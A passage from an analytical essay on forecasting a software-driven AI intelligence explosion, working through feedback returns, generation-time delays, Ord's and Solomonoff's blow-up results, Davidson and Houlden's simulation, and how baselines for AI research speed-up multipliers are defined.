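Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If training a model the size of GPT-3 took only a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson add that plentiful AI labour could get more out of each run, and that research could shift towards methods that need little compute, such as prompting.

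The first reply would restore the missing share of the feedback, but only if useful experiments don't have to get larger as software improves. If researchers have to test new ideas near the scale of the best current models, more efficient software won't reduce the compute those tests use. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each increase in hardware may also have opened up easy discoveries at a scale nobody had explored, in which case those discoveries would run out if hardware stayed fixed. They regard the question as open and suggest checking whether past advances, such as the Transformer, depended on growth in compute.

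The doubt about data is harder to quantify. Better data counts as software progress, so the loop continues if AI can produce the data, and language models already generate some of their own training material. But Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Research taste is one example, because it may take months to find out whether a project was a good choice. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that reliably scoring research tasks seems very hard. They reply that many coding tasks, such as writing clean code that does what a scientist intended, have the same problem, so a company that has built a superhuman coder may already have solved it.

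The replies make a software-only acceleration plausible, but they don't show that r will stay above 1 once the chip supply is fixed. A probability of around one half seems easier to defend than confidence either way.

### Several fields improving at once

AI research could improve hardware as well as software, and Epoch AI says that the conditions for software to accelerate alone are considerably stricter than those for both together. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examine feedback between fields in the working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth? Feedback Loops in Innovation Networks* (2026). According to Ord, the paper assumes AI can do R&D as well as a human and measures AI by its computational efficiency.

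A simple two-field example, which is not taken from their paper, shows why such feedback matters. Let AI do all the research on both software and chips, on a fixed budget. The amount of AI labour is proportional to S times C, where C is the compute that the budget buys. If half of the labour goes to each field, both build up the same research stock, Q. Leaving out the losses from crowding, S rises as Q to the power r_S and C rises as Q to the power r_C, so

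$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto S\,C \propto Q^{\,r_S + r_C}$$

The stock blows up if the returns for software (r_S) and chips (r_C) sum to more than 1. The returns add because an improvement in either field also supplies more AI labour to the other. With chess-like returns of 0.83, software progress would slow down on its own, but it would accelerate if the returns for chips were above 0.17.

Davidson's estimates for hardware are far higher than that. Eth and Davidson give them as about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warn that both may be too high. Even a fraction of those values would take the sum well past the threshold. But the example assumes that a better chip is in use as soon as AI has designed it. Kokotajlo and Lifland left chips out of their takeoff forecast because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately,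 while manufacturers need a long time to produce a new chip design at scale.

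## How delays and ceilings change the trajectory

Kokotajlo and Lifland left chips out because a new design takes so long to reach the data centre. Software also has a delay, which the equations that produce a finite-time blow-up omit. In those equations, the speed of research at each instant depends on S at that same instant, so a better training method speeds up research as soon as it is found. In practice, the method helps further research only after the company has used it to train a model, tested that model and put it to work.

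In some feedback loops, the delay is too short to matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is how long the sound takes to reach the microphone. In AI research, the steps can last months or years.

### A blow-up with a delay in it

The generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. To see its effect, take the case in which S blows up after one year, with m at 1, β at 0.8 and a starting growth rate, g₀, of 5 a year. Now suppose that the company does its research with the same AI system for a whole loop of length T, then replaces it with one that incorporates everything learned so far. The Jones law then gives

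$$S_{n+1}^{\,\beta} = S_n^{\,\beta} + \beta g_0 T\,S_n^{\,m}$$

where Sₙ is software efficiency after n loops. The table shows how far S rises from 1.

| Time | No delay | One-month loops | Three-month loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 32 | 13 | 6 |
| 9 months | 1,024 | 81 | 19 |
| 12 months | no finite value | 970 | 70 |

With a three-month delay, the gain at the end of the year is 70-fold instead of infinite. S is now finite at every date, but its growth still speeds up without limit. Once S is large, each loop raises it to roughly the power m/β, here 1.25, so S eventually outgrows any exponential and passes 200,000 after two years.

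### Ord's theorem

Ord proves a general version of this result. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth loop and Aₙ the capability of the AI after it. Capability passes every finite level before some fixed date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad A_n \to \infty$$

For capability to pass every level within a finite period, generation times have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into that period, and capability has to grow without bound as the loops go by. If only finitely many loops fit, and each adds a finite amount, the total is finite. Together the conditions are sufficient, because capability that grows without bound over those loops passes every level before the period ends.

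Neither condition can make up for the other. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, so there is no blow-up however much each loop adds, even though the first ten years would contain about 12,000 loops. If the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, and capability blows up even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to it. That blow-up would come after about a century, though, so the theorem is a poor guide to how dramatic growth would be within any period that matters to a forecaster.

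If loops can't get shorter than some minimum, growth can still accelerate, but it can't blow up to infinity. Ord thinks there almost certainly is such a minimum. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced machines for printing chips. Improving pretraining (the main, longest stage of training a model) takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same.

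### Solomonoff's series

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of the blow-up in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI then takes over the research that keeps it doubling. Once chips are twice as fast, so are the AI researchers, and the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

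Speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Ord recounts that Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that speed can grow much more slowly from one generation of machines to the next and still become infinite in finite time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the total time is still finite (3.3 years, with the same first step), but if it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

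If each loop still doubles speed but always takes six months, speed reaches 16 times its starting value after two years, when Solomonoff's series has only just finished its first doubling. The fixed loop stays ahead until the last week of year 4, when the series overtakes it. The fixed loop reaches 256 times its starting speed at the end of that year and 1,024 times a year later. This is ordinary exponential growth, because the loops never get shorter.

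A more plausible path combines the two. If the loops shrink from two years to one and then to six months, but cannot get any shorter, speed is 8 times its starting value after three and a half years and quadruples every year from then on. For Solomonoff's own version to hold, the loops would need to keep shrinking even as chip research required more and more labour and money, and factories would need to take no longer than the researchers to produce each new generation.

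### Why doubling times can mislead

Forecasters usually measure doubling times, which combine how long a loop takes with how much it adds:

$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

A shorter doubling time can therefore come from larger gains per loop, with the generation time unchanged. Suppose each loop takes six months, and capability doubles in the first loop, quadruples in the second, rises 16-fold in the third and rises 256-fold in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then about three weeks. It halves only once per loop, and each loop contains twice as many doublings as the one before, so each loop still takes six months. Capability is 32,768 times its starting value after two years, and it never becomes infinite. Someone who saw only the doubling times might wrongly predict that it would become infinite within a year, by assuming that each doubling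 takes half as long as the last.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly separates speed from feedback. When the gain from one trip around the loop is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones. The delay determines how quickly anyone can tell whether a project is above that threshold. Growth rate alone doesn't show this. A company might be improving fast because it has many chips and staff, with little help from its own AI, while one with strong feedback and a long delay might look ordinary for a while.

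Ord suggests governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. This seems useful because doubling times alone can't show whether the loops are getting shorter.

### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

The most obvious obstacle to shorter loops is training each major model from scratch, which now takes about three months. If that time were fixed, faster research would soon leave developers waiting for their next model.

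Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains can also shorten training. When a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates the resulting delay. His median guess is that once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. Halving the length of training runs as well takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling would have been enough, the company now needs two, so the delay matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

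That calculation assumes training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of a sudden transition, in which AI takes over research when progress is already about ten times as fast as today's but training runs are still long. The table shows how many months software takes to become infinite in his model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
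|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time if the first training run takes 30 days and triples it if the run takes 100 days. Much of this seems to come from sharing chips between training and research rather than from waiting for runs to finish. The versions with retraining split the compute equally between the two, while the version without retraining uses all of it for research. Halving the research compute would by itself roughly double the time. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or improvements that need no new model, such as better prompting, are large.

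The reply is a good answer to the claim that retraining would prevent any acceleration, but a weaker answer to Ord's point. The generation time would keep falling only as long as software kept improving and every other step in the loop got faster too, including testing the model and running experiments that take a fixed time. The reply also assumes that a company can organise a training run to finish that quickly. If each halving of the training time takes six doublings of software, cutting a run from 100 days to one day would take about 40 doublings, a trillionfold improvement, and software might reach its limits before then.

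### How far software can improve

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the distance to the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ basic operations. If the first AI that can fully automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of anywhere from 100 to a million times.

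People are probably far from the limit too. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. That is far too little by the rules that relate a language model's size to the amount of data it should learn from, and a brain with more data could reach the same performance with much less computation. Davidson and Houlden guess a gain of 10 to 100,000 times from this. They add a factor of at least 3 to 10 because AI researchers spend most of their lives learning about other things, and further gains for better teaching material and better learning algorithms.

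In total, they expect software to improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research. Since effective compute for training has been growing about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. They describe the estimate as a massive remaining uncertainty, and comparisons with the brain are a weak basis for it. Still, any model in which software can improve forever makes a stronger assumption.

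### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and the company never pauses to check that its AI is safe or to let people catch up with its discoveries.

The first input is how much this workforce immediately speeds up software progress. Several rough methods give multipliers between about 5 and 28. One uses a simple formula for research that gives labour and compute equal weight. In this formula, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work. Multiplying the two gives about 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have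 made some of the easier discoveries.

They assume that software has recently doubled every three months. (This is faster than the usual figures for training efficiency because it includes gains in capability.) An initial speed-up of 8 cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The simulation then moves forward one doubling at a time and updates two numbers:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i\,2^{\,p\,(1/r_i-1)}, \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i - \frac{r_0}{N}$$

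Dᵢ is the time the next doubling takes, and N is the number of doublings left before software reaches its limit. Doubling the AI workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2ᵖ, where p is about 0.3 in the median case. Unlike in the earlier calculations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit, where progress stops. The starting value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

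The next table follows a single run with the middle value of each input, including a limit 11 years of AI progress away. Because software has supplied only half of recent progress, 11 years of overall progress from software alone means 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings. (A footnote in the paper converts at four doublings a year, which would leave 44. But then even the most distant limit would be too near for ten years of progress, so the published results seem to rest on the larger number.)

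| Time since AI took over research | Doublings so far | r | Pace of software progress relative to recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.20 | 8 |
| 5 months | about 15 | 1.00 | 11 |
| 12 months | about 35 | 0.72 | 5 |
| 24 months | about 47 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Progress speeds up for five months and then slows permanently. The company makes about 4.4 years of overall AI progress in the first year and about 1.5 in the second. The feedback loop raises the speed surprisingly little here, from 8 to 11 times the recent pace. Most of the gain comes from the initial jump and from r staying close to 1 long enough to preserve it. Training runs would have to become only about a quarter shorter between the start and the peak, so retraining is mainly a problem for the initial eightfold jump.

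Davidson and Houlden run their model many times with randomly drawn inputs. In about 60 per cent of runs, software progress compresses more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one year, and in about 20 per cent it compresses more than ten years. When the period is four months instead of one year, these shares fall to about 40 and 10 per cent. They read AI 2027's median forecast as roughly ten years of progress in 13 months, which puts it among the fastest fifth of their runs. Compressing thirty years of progress into one year would require about 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement, or a new approach to AI that made effective compute a poor guide to progress.

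Adding retraining to the model barely changes the chance of three years of progress in one year, which goes from 56 to 57 per cent. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17 to 19 per cent, because the same adjustment that slows the acceleration also slows the later decline. In another version, where AI help builds up over five years instead of arriving at once, the chance of ten years in one is 32 per cent. The gradual build-up isn't necessarily the cause, because that version also starts with a higher r and more distant limits to reflect its earlier starting date.

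The forecast depends heavily on how r falls as software approaches its limit, and Davidson and Houlden say their assumption about this could easily be wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached its limit and then dropped to zero, the run in the table would complete all 11 years of progress in about ten and a half months. If r fell below 1 soon after the start, because further gains needed experiments too large for the available chips, the first year would bring less progress than the table shows. Both cases have the same starting r and the same limit, so the choice between them can change the forecast as much as a large error in the starting r, and there is hardly any evidence for either.

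The need for better training data might cause a further delay. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that today's methods for improving data draw on human work, such as expert demonstrations and existing software that models learn to reproduce. Once AI is better than any expert, it will have to make better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, since models can already produce some data of superhuman quality by practising on problems and learning from the results.

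### From one exponential to a faster one

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability and gets a path with four phases:

1. While people do nearly all the research, capability grows exponentially at its ordinary rate.
2. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each loop still improves capability by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
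4. Capability approaches its ceiling, and growth slows until the curve is flat.

The loops that shrink to six months and stop there go through the first three phases. For the last, the usual method is to add a term that starts small and grows to cancel the rest:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

Growth is 1 per cent slower than an exponential when A is a hundredth of the ceiling K, and 50 per cent slower when A is half of K. Someone measuring progress early on would therefore have almost no chance of estimating K from the shape of the curve.

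The ceiling could also be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of compute, and a lack of training data in fields where people can't easily write down what they know. An intelligence explosion might also stall because of weaknesses in the AI that started it, so two explosions might end at different levels.

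In Davidson and Houlden's median run, the pace peaks and then declines, with no steady third phase, because r falls with every doubling from the start. Ord instead assumes that each loop brings the same percentage gain until the ceiling is near. That seems rather generous, since research usually gets harder, although growth in compute could offset some of the added difficulty. Ord himself doubts that the process will get this far. In a July 2026 podcast interview with Wiblin, he said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the word "probably".

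None of these limits guarantees a manageable pace. If M rose to 10 and stayed there, the project would do ten human-only years of research in every calendar year. Ord makes the same point about a curve that keeps its shape but runs ten times as fast. Even if progress accelerated no further, safety researchers and governments would have one year to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken ten.

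The ten years here are years of work by a project with a fixed staff, but real projects grow. If human effort had been growing at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year (about 65 per cent annually), as in the earlier example of a permanent doubling, a year at an M of 10 would produce only about four years of software progress at the old rate. To produce ten years of progress at that rate in one year, research effort would have to grow at a continuous rate of 5 a year. Growth in human effort would still supply 0.5 of that, so M would have to grow at a rate of 4.5, from 10 to 10 × e^4.5, or about 900, by the end of the year.

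## Choosing and updating the human-only baseline

The difference between those ten years and four comes from the growth of the imagined human-only project, which can also change in other ways. AI companies hire people and buy chips every year, and they may later let go of staff whose work AI has taken over. Researchers come to think of AI as an ordinary tool. Forecasters often treat the recent trend in AI progress as the normal pace, but that trend already includes some help from AI. A forecaster therefore has to say which human-only project they mean and use the same one for both the distance and the speed.

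### A baseline that keeps growing

The rule that a project covers M human-only years per calendar year holds only if the baseline's research effort is constant. Suppose instead that people without AI would put in an effort of R_h(t) at time t, and that with AI the project puts in M times as much. S depends on how much research the project has done in total, so the human-only time τ for the same progress is the time the human-only project would need to do the same total:

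$$\int_0^{\tau} R_h(u)\,du = \int_0^{t} M(u)\,R_h(u)\,du$$

Both projects start from the same S, so β and the size of the research stock drop out. If R_h is constant, it cancels and leaves the simpler rule. If human effort grows at a continuous rate g and M is constant, the integrals give

$$\tau = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + M\,(e^{gt}-1)\right)$$

With an M of 10 and a g of 0.5, the company does the equivalent of 13 years of human-only research at its starting size in one year. The growing human-only project would take 4.0 years to do the same amount, as in the earlier example. If the company instead freezes its staff for the year, it does the equivalent of ten such years, which would take the growing human-only project 3.6 years.

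Differentiating the first equation shows why the year is worth so little:

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = M(t)\,\frac{R_h(t)}{R_h(\tau)}$$

After one year with AI, the company has reached the point that people alone would have reached in year four, when the human-only project would be putting in 4.5 times as much effort as it does after one year. So even though M stays constant, the company's rate of progress along the trend falls from ten times the normal rate at the start of the year to 2.2 times by the end.

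The table shows how much progress one year at a constant M produces. In the last two columns, the company's human effort grows in line with the trend.

| M | Years of frozen-staff research | Years of trend progress, effort growing 20% a year | Years of trend progress, effort growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
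| 100 | 100 | 15.7 | 8.4 |

The choice of baseline matters a lot for how one reads AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland put 118 human-only years between the superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence, assuming a fixed staff. A human-only project whose effort grew by 50 per cent a year would do the same research in about 8 years; at 20 per cent a year, it would take 16. Davidson and Houlden read the same forecast as roughly ten years of progress, which is in that range, although their ten years also include the ordinary contribution of compute.

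### Why AI 2027 doesn't use the company's own staff

The most obvious baseline for a company in 2028 is the same company in 2028 with its AI switched off, but M measured against this baseline can change even when the AI hasn't.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 900, and that progress is proportional to the total. The progress multiplier, M, is 1,000/100, or 10. If the company then lays off 50 researchers, its research slows by 5 per cent, but M rises to 950/50, or 19. Someone tracking only M would wrongly conclude that the company's AI had nearly doubled in value.

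Extra chips can have a similar effect. In the AI Futures Model's throughput formula, with the same middle-of-the-range settings as before, coding a hundred times as fast multiplies the number of experiments by 3.9. If the company also had ten times as many chips, people working without AI would run 2.5 times as many experiments, because slow coding would still limit them. People working with AI would run 3.1 times as many, because they were short of chips. The ratio of experiments with AI to experiments without it would rise from 3.9 to 4.9, even though the AI was the same.

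Kokotajlo and Lifland give both of these as reasons for fixing the baseline. They project the staff and compute of one reference company, the fictional OpenBrain, by extending the growth trends from before AI began to automate research. They use the same projection for every other company's M. To find the M of a rival's AI, they compare how fast OpenBrain's projected staff would work with that AI and with no AI. They assume that any new researchers in the projection get time to learn how the company and its models work.

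The layoffs then leave M at 10, because neither side of the comparison includes the company's real staff. The forecasters treat their milestones the same way. To reach the superhuman coder milestone, a company has to run 30 copies of the AI for every researcher it *would have had* under projections made in 2025, so it can't reach the milestone sooner by cutting its workforce.

Under this rule, M no longer describes the speed of any real company. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that it isn't a multiplier on a company's staff at the time. A company with excellent AI and a tenth of OpenBrain's chips would have the same M as OpenBrain but progress much more slowly. They say they are unsure about this trade-off and call their rule the least bad one they have found. The rule seems good for comparing AI systems but weaker for predicting when a particular company will make advances, since that also requires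 knowing the company's staff and compute.

The multiplier M also depends on a projection of human effort without AI, which gets harder to check each year. Suppose one forecaster thinks this effort would have grown at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, and another thinks 25 per cent. After five years their baselines differ by a factor of 3.5. Once AI does nearly all the work, their values of M for the same system at the same real speed will differ by almost as much.

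AI 2027's own calculation has a smaller inconsistency, because H assumes that the number of researchers stays fixed while the baseline for M follows growth trends. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the baseline's starting conditions at March 2027, and it isn't entirely clear whether the growth continues during the takeoff. If it does, at 50 per cent a year, the median gaps take under nine months instead of about ten. The mismatch is small only because the takeoff is so short, and it would be large in a takeoff that lasted five years.

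### Which AI the baseline may use

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow the human-only project a limited use of AI, which they call a "static role". They want M to measure only AI's help with the kinds of work that human researchers now do.

Under this rule, a stronger model can speed up progress without changing M, which is slightly odd. Suppose it replaces the previous model in writing synthetic training data, and the data gets better. That speeds up progress, but seemingly on both sides of the comparison, so M stays the same. The gain would have counted if people had used the stronger model to redesign how they generate data. In practice the line between the two cases must be hard to draw.

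The baseline also has a date. To turn their definition into an answerable question, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a week with AI systems from after 2024 to a number of weeks without them, so the human-only project can keep the tools of 2024. This makes little difference, because the forecasters estimate that those tools add 3 to 8 per cent. An M of 5 on this baseline is about 5.2 to 5.4 against no AI at all. The difference would be much larger if somebody in 2028 treated the coding agents of 2026 as ordinary tools and included them in the baseline.

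### Fixing the date instead

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model instead defined its milestones by what a system would do if dropped into the present day. A system counts as an automated coder if, with 5 per cent of a present-day project's compute, it would get as much coding done on its own as the project's human coders would without AI. The test for a superhuman AI researcher compares its research taste with that of a present-day staff in which everyone is as good as the best person.

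A fixed baseline keeps the staff, chips and problems the same for every system, so forecasters can compare a system from 2027 with one from 2030. The baseline is also like an existing company except that it lacks AI, so forecasters can ask that company's employees about it. AI 2027's projected OpenBrain gets further from anyone's experience over time.

Because the date is fixed, the test does not reflect what happens when the system arrives. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumes, a company has about 18 times as many chips after three years. Five per cent of those chips can run about 18 times as many copies of the same model as five per cent of today's. The company might therefore replace all its coders with a system that would fail the test on today's chips. "Present day" must also mean a specific date, because the test gets easier if forecasters move the date forward with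 each new edition.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes the automated coder in more practical terms, as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is closer to a decision a company might actually face, but it brings back the earlier problem, because a company with few engineers and many chips would give up its engineers sooner, even with the same AI. AI could also meet the two descriptions on different dates.

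### Comparing with a historical pace

In its 2025 survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR used a historical baseline instead of the imaginary company. The survey's threefold speed-up, which would have to happen before 2029, is relative to the growth of effective compute from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. AI gave researchers little help for most of those six years, and because the period is over, later hiring or layoffs can't change the baseline.

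Even this baseline takes some imagination, because no single benchmark covers models as different as those of 2018 and 2029. METR asked forecasters to picture a panel of experts who judge how much the models are worth economically. The larger problem is that effective compute mixes spending on chips with better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace, a threefold speed-up needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}M + \tfrac{1}{2}c = 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 6 - c$$

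where c is the growth of compute relative to its old rate, and M here multiplies the old growth rate of S. The threshold of 5, which holds when compute grows as before, falls to 4 if compute growth doubles and rises to 6 if it stops.

The same baseline could miss a real effect of AI. METR points out that just keeping up the current rate of progress takes investment that companies may not be able to sustain. If compute growth stopped and AI doubled the pace of software progress, overall progress would continue at its historical rate, and this baseline would show no acceleration. A human-only baseline would show that progress would have halved without AI.

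METR's respondents thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely, so the mixing probably matters less for their answers than it might have. Ambiguity about the baseline period may matter more. METR's plain-language description of the threefold speed-up is getting the last three years of improvement, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, in a single year. If progress was faster in those years than in 2018 to 2024, this description sets a higher bar. METR saw signs that some participants understood the concepts differently from others.

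### Help that is already in the trend

Most forecasts take their idea of a normal year from the recent past, and by now the recent past includes AI assistance. Suppose AI already makes research 1.2 times as fast as people would manage alone, and a future system will make it 6 times as fast. Compared with today's pace, the future system is worth 6/1.2, or 5. The general rule is

$$M_{\text{against B}} = \frac{M_{\text{against A}}}{M_{\text{of B against A}}}$$

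Here A is no AI and B is today's way of working.

The time estimate has to use the same baseline as the multiplier. Suppose closing a gap would take ten years at today's pace, with staff and chips held constant, and 12 years for people working without AI. Today's multiplier is then 1.2, and a future multiplier of 6 relative to people alone is a multiplier of 5 relative to today's pace. Dividing 12 by 6 gives two years, and so does dividing ten by 5. A forecaster who divides ten by 6 gets 20 months, which counts today's 1.2 speedup twice. Dividing 12 by 5 gives 29 months, which leaves that speedup out.

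The size of the present speed-up is uncertain, but it is probably no longer negligible. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI multiplies labour in AI R&D by 1.7. With his rough exponent of 0.55, this makes research about 1.3 times as fast. Counting a factor of that size twice would make every forecast wait about a quarter too short.

The AI Futures Project made a version of this mistake in its own model. To use time horizons, the forecasters had to convert the time-horizon trend from a function of date to a function of effective compute, and they did this using a simulated human-only history. To make the simulation easier, they assumed that progress today ran at the human-only rate.

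For example, suppose effective compute would grow tenfold a year without AI, half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from software, and AI speeds up the software part by a factor of 1.2. Effective compute then actually grows by 1.1 factors of ten a year. If extending the time-horizon trend puts the automated coder three years away, the real distance is 3.3 factors of ten, but a forecaster who assumes the human-only rate will calculate 3.0. The simulation of future progress does include AI help, so it covers those 3.0 factors of ten at 1.1 a year and reaches the automated coder in 2.7 years. The forecast is about three months early even if AI never gets any better at research. The forecasters list the correction among minor code changes, which seems fair while AI help is small, but the error would have grown with every update.

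Dividing a measured trend by today's M can remove too much. If human effort grows by 50 per cent a year and AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, then after a full year S is growing only 11 per cent faster than it would have without AI, because part of the gain has gone into harder problems. A trend measured over several years also includes earlier years when AI helped less. To remove AI's contribution, a forecaster needs to simulate how it built up over time.

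Measuring the present speed-up directly would be useful, but people who will work without AI are getting harder to find. In METR's first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower. In the second, which began in August 2025, so many developers refused to work without AI that METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and its estimate of the speed-up probably too low.

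The comparison could also err in the other direction. A developer who has relied on AI for two years may be out of practice without it, and comparing against their unaided work would then make AI look more valuable than it is. AI 2027's rules allow time for newly hired people to adapt, but not for people who have forgotten how to work by hand to relearn. Either error would change the measured M even if the AI stayed the same.

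### When ratios can be multiplied

If nobody can compare the AI of 2028 directly with no AI, one could compare it with the AI of 2026, compare the AI of 2026 with the tools of 2024, and multiply the results. Statisticians build long price indices in much the same way. If the tools of 2024 made research 1.05 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the AI of 2026 makes it 1.3 times as fast as it was with those tools, then M for the AI of 2026 relative to no AI is about 1.37.

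The multiplication is exact when both ratios refer to the same staff, chips, problems and starting S, since the speed in the middle cancels. When the circumstances differ, the answer depends on how AI, people and chips work together. In Kwa's simpler model for METR, with f again the share of tasks that AI can do,

$$M = \frac{\left(\dfrac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}}{L^{\alpha}\, C^{\zeta}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}$$

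For any given f, staff and chips cancel, so someone could measure one ratio at a small company in 2026 and another at a large one in 2028 and still get the right product. Layoffs wouldn't raise M either, because AI multiplies human work in this model, whereas it adds to human work in the example with 900 AI researchers.

The AI Futures Model lacks this property because a shortage of chips limits how much faster coding can help. With the same throughput formula and settings, an AI that makes coding ten times as fast raises throughput 2.1-fold on today's chips. Some years later, when the company has ten times as many chips, a second AI makes coding ten times faster again and doubles throughput relative to the first AI. Multiplying the two ratios gives a linked figure of 4.3. But compared with no AI, the second AI raises throughput 3.9-fold on the old chips and 4.9-fold on the new ones, so the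 linked figure isn't the right M for either.

The error is modest here, and a short chain measured over a year or two would probably do little harm. Long chains are riskier because chips tend to get more plentiful in each later comparison, which makes the errors likely to point in the same direction and accumulate.

A change in what researchers choose to work on can distort the estimate of M even more. Suppose people can make a certain advance in three months with a few large training runs, or in ten months by writing and testing a lot of complicated software around an existing model. Without AI, they choose the large runs. AI cuts the first route to two months and the second to one, so the company switches to the second. M is the time for the best human route divided by the time for the best AI route, which is 3. Timing only the large runs would give 1.5, and timing only the software work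 would give 10.

If the next AI does the software work four times as fast as the previous one, it needs a quarter of a month, and M is 12. Multiplying the successive speedups gives this answer if the first speedup is 3, but gives 40 if the first is 10. Experiments that set people a fixed list of tasks can overstate the first speedup, because the tasks on which AI helps most may be ones that people working without AI would have avoided.

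Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that different AI capabilities may lead a company to pursue different research agendas, and they ask readers to reduce these differences to a single dimension "for simplicity". For forecasting, this means counting each side's progress towards the same capability, by whichever route is fastest for that side. This is easy in the example above because both routes lead to the same advance. Real agendas usually lead to somewhat different AI systems, so a forecaster has to judge how much of one kind of progress is worth a given amount of the other.

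### Work that people could never do

All these conversions assume that the human-only project would eventually make the same progress. The Jones law includes this assumption because any steady research effort, however small, eventually takes S past any finite level. M is therefore always finite in models based on that law. In reality, people without AI might never make some discoveries. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare these to the many human discoveries that chimpanzees could never have made.

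Suppose an AI makes a discovery in a month. If people would have needed a century, M is 1,200. If they would have needed 10,000 years, M is 120,000, even though the AI did the same work. If they would never have made the discovery, neither H nor M has a finite value, so dividing H by M can't recover the month the AI took. A forecaster who thinks such a discovery is needed to get from one milestone to the next has to estimate the AI's time directly or compare the AI with an earlier AI that could also have made the discovery. The second method gives a finite ratio, but the ratio no longer compares the AI with people.

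AI 2027's last gap, from the superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, comes close to this situation. The 80 per cent range for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, though they can imagine software progress slowing that much when compute is fixed. A million years of research by one company's staff is also hard to interpret.

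The scenario shows M reaching 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading this figure as a mixture. The AI would have an M of 1,000 in some fields, a much higher M in others, and an infinite M in others, which in effect "averages out" to a million. But an ordinary average is infinite if M is infinite in any field with a positive weight. Averaging 1/M and inverting the result can give a finite figure, because the infinite fields contribute zero to the average. If every field had an M of either 1,000 or infinity, this method would give a million only if the fields at 1,000 had a thousandth of the total weight.

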